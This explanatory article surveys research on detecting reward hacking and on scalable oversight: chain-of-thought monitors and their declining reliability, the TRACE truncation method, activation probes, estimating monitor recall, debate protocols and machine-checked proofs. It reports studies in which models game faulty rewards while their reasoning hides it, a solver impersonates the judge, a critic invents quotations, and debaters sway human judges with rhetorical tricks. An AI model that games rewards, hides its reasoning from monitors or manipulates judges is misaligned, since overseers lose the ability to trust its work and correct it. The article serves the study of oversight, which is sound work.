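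The method depends on the model mentioning the hack in its reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on faulty rewards for three tasks. One reward favoured answers above the word limit stated in the prompt. Another favoured one company's answers over another's when people had liked both equally. The third favoured code that passed only some of the tests. For comparison, they trained the same models on correct rewards.

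The models trained on faulty rewards hacked in 87% of runs on average, versus 5% for the others. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the hacked runs. In the first task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the word limit, but the answers could be three times that limit. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reasoned about what the prompt asked for while training changed what they produced.

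The low figure applies to monitors that read only the chain of thought. A program that counts words would have caught every hack in the first task. But a developer has to know which output to measure, and chain-of-thought monitoring is supposed to help with hacks that nobody has anticipated.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a method that makes reward hacking easier to detect but does not stop it. They had a language model examine runs with high and low rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour, then added this description to the training prompts. The models began to state the faulty aim in their reasoning, and monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect such behaviour, improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

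Developers can also check whether the reasoning is informative in general. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. These ratings describe normal behaviour and, according to Emmons and colleagues, do not replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

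### Monitorability in September 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. The system card compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. In tests where nobody asked Astra to evade monitoring, the two monitors that saw the reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, while the monitor that saw only the actions did better. Some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests.

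Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that often left out information the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others.

OpenAI adds that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and it expects many highly destructive acts to be detectable from a model's actions alone. Deliberately poor work is harder to detect this way because it can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI takes the decline seriously and wants auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

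Its simulation also shows how the definition of an alarm affects review time. The monitor, which sees both reasoning and actions, gave 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs one of the two highest severity ratings, so people could review them in 17 hours at half an hour each. It gave 13.6% of the runs a lower rating, and reviewing those would take about 3,700 hours. Outside artificial tests, every alarm with the highest rating has so far been false.

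### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, does not rely on what the reasoning says. It assumes that a hack usually takes less effort than the task, so a hacking model can earn the reward before it has finished reasoning. The method needs the model, its reasoning and the proxy reward:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30%.
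2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and record the average reward.
3. Plot the reward against the share of reasoning used, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the run if the area exceeds the average for the same model before training.

Suppose an honest model earns an average reward of 0.2 until it has completed 90% of its reasoning, and 1 after that. The area is 0.2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.28. If a hacking model's reward goes from 0.2 to 1 after only 10%, the area is 0.92.

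Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on small models they had trained with known loopholes, such as a problem number that gave away the answer. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are real and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one comparison on maths problems, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and a chain-of-thought monitor about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1.

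F1 scores depend on how common hacks are in the test data. The detector from the opening example would score 0.96 if half of all runs contained a hack, but 0.48 if 1% did. The results therefore show that TRACE beat the monitor on the same data, but not how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary training.

TRACE needs no stronger model as a judge, but it needs many extra answers. With ten cut-off points and the five answers per point that Wang and colleagues used for maths, each run requires 50. The method also helped to find an unknown loophole, the revealing problem numbers, when the researchers grouped runs by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups.

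The method works poorly when an honest model can also answer early, for example by guessing on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, so an early correct answer may be weaker evidence of hacking than it was for the small models in these experiments. The threshold will also be too high if the model already hacked before training.

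### Probes of internal activations

A detector can also use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The developer records activations from runs already labeled as hacked or honest and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes very little computation compared with running the model.

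A probe could in principle detect a hack that doesn't appear in the written reasoning, but it learns whatever distinguishes the labelled examples. If all the known hacks involve edited tests, the probe may detect only test editing. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring, so it is too early to rely on probes as a replacement.

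### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the detector raises an alarm gives the agent a new proxy to train on. The agent can increase this proxy by hacking less or by hacking in ways that the detector misses, and training reinforces both.

In the opening example, the penalty removes the reward from 95 hacked runs but leaves it for the five that the detector missed. Training then reinforces whatever those five have in common. Hacks become rarer at first, but further optimisation can make the undetected kind common, and the detector's recall on the new model may then be close to zero. The penalty also falls on 198 honest runs, so training discourages whatever led the detector to flag them.

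Wang and colleagues report that when OpenAI trained a model against a chain-of-thought monitor, strong optimisation pressure led to hacking that no longer showed in the model's reasoning. They expect the same problem if developers train against TRACE scores, but have not tested this.

Developers can instead use alarms to find and repair loopholes. Luo and colleagues traced hacks to the weaknesses that allowed them, repaired those weaknesses, replayed the recorded hacks and then let agents try the tasks again from scratch. The new attempts were necessary because blocking one route to protected information sometimes left another open. After the final repairs in three case studies, no new attempt reached the protected information, and the judges found every new pass legitimate.

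A developer who keeps changing the training until the detector stops raising alarms may end up with a model whose hacks the detector misses, although this selects for such hacks far less strongly than training on the detector's output does. A second detector that is not used in any of these decisions gives a more independent check.

Reasoning can also be uninformative when the monitor is left out of training. Yan and Hewitt used no monitor in training, and the reasoning still did not reveal most hacks. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet during reinforcement learning Astra became better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI is still investigating why.

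### What a detection rate leaves out

To calculate recall, a developer has to know the total number of hacks, including those nobody found. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the solutions that at least one detector had flagged, spot-checked a few others and assumed the rest were honest. They therefore counted any hack that the detectors and spot checks missed as an honest solution, so the true recall may be lower than reported.

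Huang and colleagues point out the same problem in their own results. One panel of language models decided which runs were hacks and another tried to detect them, so a hack that both panels missed does not appear in the figures. The detecting panel missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks (6.5%). If both panels missed another 50, the true miss rate would be 15%.

Using two detectors helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose one finds 60 hacks, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second detector found two-thirds of the first one's hacks, so if it also finds two-thirds of all hacks, there are 75 in total, including five that neither detector found. But if there are another 30 hacks of a kind that neither can detect, the lists are the same and the estimate is still 75.

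Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs avoids this assumption, provided that the reviewers can recognise a hack. In the opening example, 9,707 runs raise no alarm. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no hacks, they can be 95% confident only that the detector missed at most about 95 hacks. It caught 95, so its recall might be as low as 50%. To show that it missed at most five, they would have to read about 3,800 unflagged runs without finding a hack. That would take 1,900 hours, compared with 147 hours for checking the alarms.

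Changes in the number of alarms are also ambiguous. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 34 alarms at the two highest severity levels and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The number could fall this much without any change in behaviour if the monitor's recall on Astra were about half its recall on Sol. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence of a real improvement, because their judges relied mainly on actions. In one benchmark, the judges found hacks on 71 of the 104 tasks that Sol passed and none of the 96 that Astra passed, though the test conditions were not identical. To interpret such a drop, a developer has to measure the monitor's recall again for each new model, using hacks whose labels do not depend on the monitor.

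## How a weak verifier can check a stronger agent

Reviewers can label a hack only if they recognise it, and a strong agent may produce work that they cannot judge. But checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. An agent that claims 8,051 is not prime can give the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can check them with one multiplication. For two 300-digit primes, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time.

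A completed Sudoku is easy to check, because each row, column and box must contain every digit once. The claim that a Sudoku has no solution is harder to support, since it covers every possible way of filling the grid. Many safety claims, such as "this program never deletes a user's files", also cover every possible case. The agent may not be able to establish such a claim in a single message, but it sometimes can in a conversation with the verifier.

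### Random questions

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to them, and a prover says the colours differ. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row.

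Random questions can also check very long calculations. Suppose the prover claims to know the total of a formula over all 2⁶⁴ settings of 64 bits, where the formula is a polynomial of low degree:

1. The prover sends a polynomial g in one variable, which should give the subtotal for each value of the first bit.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r from a large range and asks the prover to justify g(r), the total when the first variable is fixed at r.
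3. They repeat this for the other variables. When all 64 have random values, the verifier evaluates the formula once.

If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k values, so a random r almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to justify, which the verifier then catches in the last step. In 1992, Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE, given a prover with unlimited computing power.

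The method requires a formula that the verifier can evaluate even when a "bit" has a value other than 0 or 1, such as 5,317. Human judgement has no such formula, since nobody can say how fair a contract would be if a yes-or-no fact about it had the value 5,317. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false in general for computations that consult a black box such as a human judge.

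A single prover can still be enough if the result does not depend on any small group of judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols for this case, based on spot checks. If a result stays the same when up to 5% of the judgements change, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 5% of them, and 59 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The prover must also show that it asked the judges the right questions. When a single false judgement can change the result, spot checks will probably miss it, so debate adds a second agent to find it.

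### Debate over a long sum

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and give their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. Training rewards each agent for winning, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

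Suppose Alice claims that eight invoices add up to 38, and Bob says this is wrong. In each round, Alice gives a total for each half of the disputed invoices, the judge checks that the two totals add up to her previous claim, and Bob picks a half to dispute.

| Disputed invoices | Alice's total | True total | Alice's totals for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 38 | 36 | 17 and 21 | Second half |
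| 5 to 8 | 21 | 19 | 12 and 9 | First half |
| 5 and 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 and 8 | Second half |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | – | – |

The judge checks invoice 6, sees that its amount is 6, not 8, and declares Bob the winner. Bob can always find something to dispute, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its two subtotals is wrong. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct subtotals throughout, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct invoice.

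With about a million invoices, the debate takes 20 rounds, and the judge still reads only one invoice. If only one entry were false, a judge who picked an invoice at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

Irving and colleagues hope that debates in ordinary language can narrow a question in a similar way. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument, so the judge doesn't have to consider everything relevant to the choice.

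### What optimal play assumes

Irving and colleagues study debate mathematically by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. If one agent, Alice, presents evidence and nobody replies, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. If a second agent, Bob, can reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another layer of statement and reply. With a polynomial number of rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

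The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies its rules correctly. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. Their practical proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge may need to read very little. In its protocol for a calculation with s simple logical steps, Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks that step against its two inputs. The judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. The paper also proves that, for every problem that debate can efficiently settle, the judge only needs to read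 a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input size. These results also assume all-powerful debaters, and they don't account for how hard the bits are to judge.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

Bob can find a false subtotal by adding up the invoices. But if Alice gives a false count of the primes below a 300-digit number, Bob has no known way to find the true count in a practical amount of time. We can therefore infer little about whether a real agent could win from a theorem that assumes Bob has unlimited computing power.

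Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this scheme, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out a complete argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge consults people about that step only. For an argument with T steps, the debaters' work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays fixed. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their answers.

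People often disagree, so the paper also covers judgements that are partly random. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks a group of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The theorem for random judgements has these assumptions:

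- The argument can be written out at a length that people could check if they had enough time.
- The debaters can accurately predict human judgements.
- If every probability of a "yes" from the human judges shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ, for some known K.

The number of human answers then grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument. But even with K equal to 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed question. K can be as large as T when errors add up over the whole argument, and in that case the protocol saves nothing.

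### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step can take a lot of work, so ideally Alice would summarise her argument and expand only the part that Bob disputes. But this gives a liar a new strategy. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

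Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. However, the test does not reveal the factors, and to say which range contains one he would have to find it. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she can set this trap without being any more capable than Bob. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. They propose a different division of labour:

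1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, for d levels in all, until people can judge what remains.

Alice gains reward if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses reward if she is wrong. Bob's later, more detailed estimates are the standard for his earlier ones, and human judgement is the standard in the last round.

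In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, people then settle whether the claim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and Bob never has to find the factor.

The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Stability here means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The theorem also shows that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her argument is not stable.

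For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. In an ordinary proof, one false step ruins the conclusion, so ρ equals q, its highest possible value, and the guarantee requires as much work as checking every step. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments that a few errors would overturn.

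Bob's computation and the size of Alice's payoff also limit how far she can break down a claim. Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is about a four-millionth of the most she could win or lose in the last round, so training would have to pick up a very small difference in payoff.

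Finally, the theorem matches Bob to a particular Alice, so developers need a training method that reaches this balance between the two. The training goal can matter a great deal. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses a related protocol and gives an example where debaters allow many mistakes if they minimise their worst-case loss but few if they minimise regret.

### When the judge is wrong

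In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) objects that debate requires the human judge to be correct and unbiased, and that doubly-efficient debate excludes problems whose solutions have no transcript short enough for people to check. For instance, a strong agent might recognise a promising drug without being able to explain its choice in steps a chemist could follow.

Defenders have only a partial answer to the second objection. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate lists the same problem as an open question. Prover-estimator debate does not require Alice to write out the whole transcript, but its theorem still assumes that a checkable transcript exists. The original version of debate does not assume this, but it does assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

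The first objection is easier to answer when mistakes are random. The theorem for random judgements allows for disagreement between people, and Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each of 11 people is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most judges share. If 80% of people hold the same misconception, a majority of 11 randomly chosen judges will be wrong about 99% of the time. A debater trained to win would have an incentive to steer the argument towards such a question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse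 juries may reduce the problem.

### Debates before human and model judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge and had it identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

By 2024, researchers were testing debates between language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not read the text being debated. Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when judges could see all the information. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from helping the judge reason.

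Two papers found that judges became more accurate, rather than more often misled, as debaters got better at winning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters were trained to win through self-play. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), researchers selected debating strategies only for how often they won. The 2025 paper calls its result "relatively weak evidence" that the best possible debaters would bring out the truth.

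Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. Hearing from the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

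In the three of five pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is the more useful improvement for training, because an accepted wrong answer earns a reward. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so developers could save computation by using a single critique. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

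Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The researchers gave about half of the judges a mistaken belief about the topic at the start, which helps explain why the first figure is below 50%. The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above random guessing, and a reward that is wrong so often would give an agent many errors to exploit. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate had mixed effects when language models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although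 the fall could be due to chance.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily debaters can manipulate human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

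The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six language models, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to manipulate people, and training against human judges could produce stronger tricks.

### Training a solver and a critic

If the judge's verdict is used as a reward, debate has to keep helping the judge while models are trained to maximise that reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, it also saw a critique, and the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The same model wrote both the solutions and the critiques. The table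 gives the highest accuracy each version reached on problems outside the training data.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the solver did not learn to insert such comments. Developers who use a critic therefore have less need to stop training at the right moment.

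The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues with a similar set-up, in which accuracy improved but reward hacking got worse.

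Debate training took more steps than training without a critic. All the problems had definite answers, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as judging a research plan, where a persuasive mistake is harder to expose.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof is the clearest success in checking a stronger agent. A proof assistant such as Lean lets people and AI systems write mathematics in a formal language. Its proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, no matter how the agent found the proof.

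A reward for an accepted proof is much harder to hack than a reward for passing unit tests, because a proof covers every case and not just the tested ones. The agent would have to exploit a bug in the checker or add a false axiom, and developers can catch an added axiom by listing the axioms that the proof uses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised their debate theorem on random judgements in the proof checker Lean, and they advise readers unsure about the constants to trust the formal version over the paper's. The paper on prover-estimator debate had no such check, and an early version defined stability in a way that made the proof of its main theorem wrong. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof, but instead three later co-authors found and corrected the error.

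However, a checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker will accept a short proof that it does. The same can happen in mathematics. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. If someone leaves out the word "positive", an agent can disprove the statement by setting a to 0 and b equal to c. In both cases the proof is valid, and only a person who knows what the statement was meant to express can find the fault.

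In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only some of them had formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the unformalised results could contain errors, according to The Next Web. If a mathematician needed a week to check each manuscript by hand, checking all 722 would take about 14 years. For a formalised result, the mathematician only has to check that the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses correctly express the intended result, although in advanced mathematics those definitions can be long and difficult.
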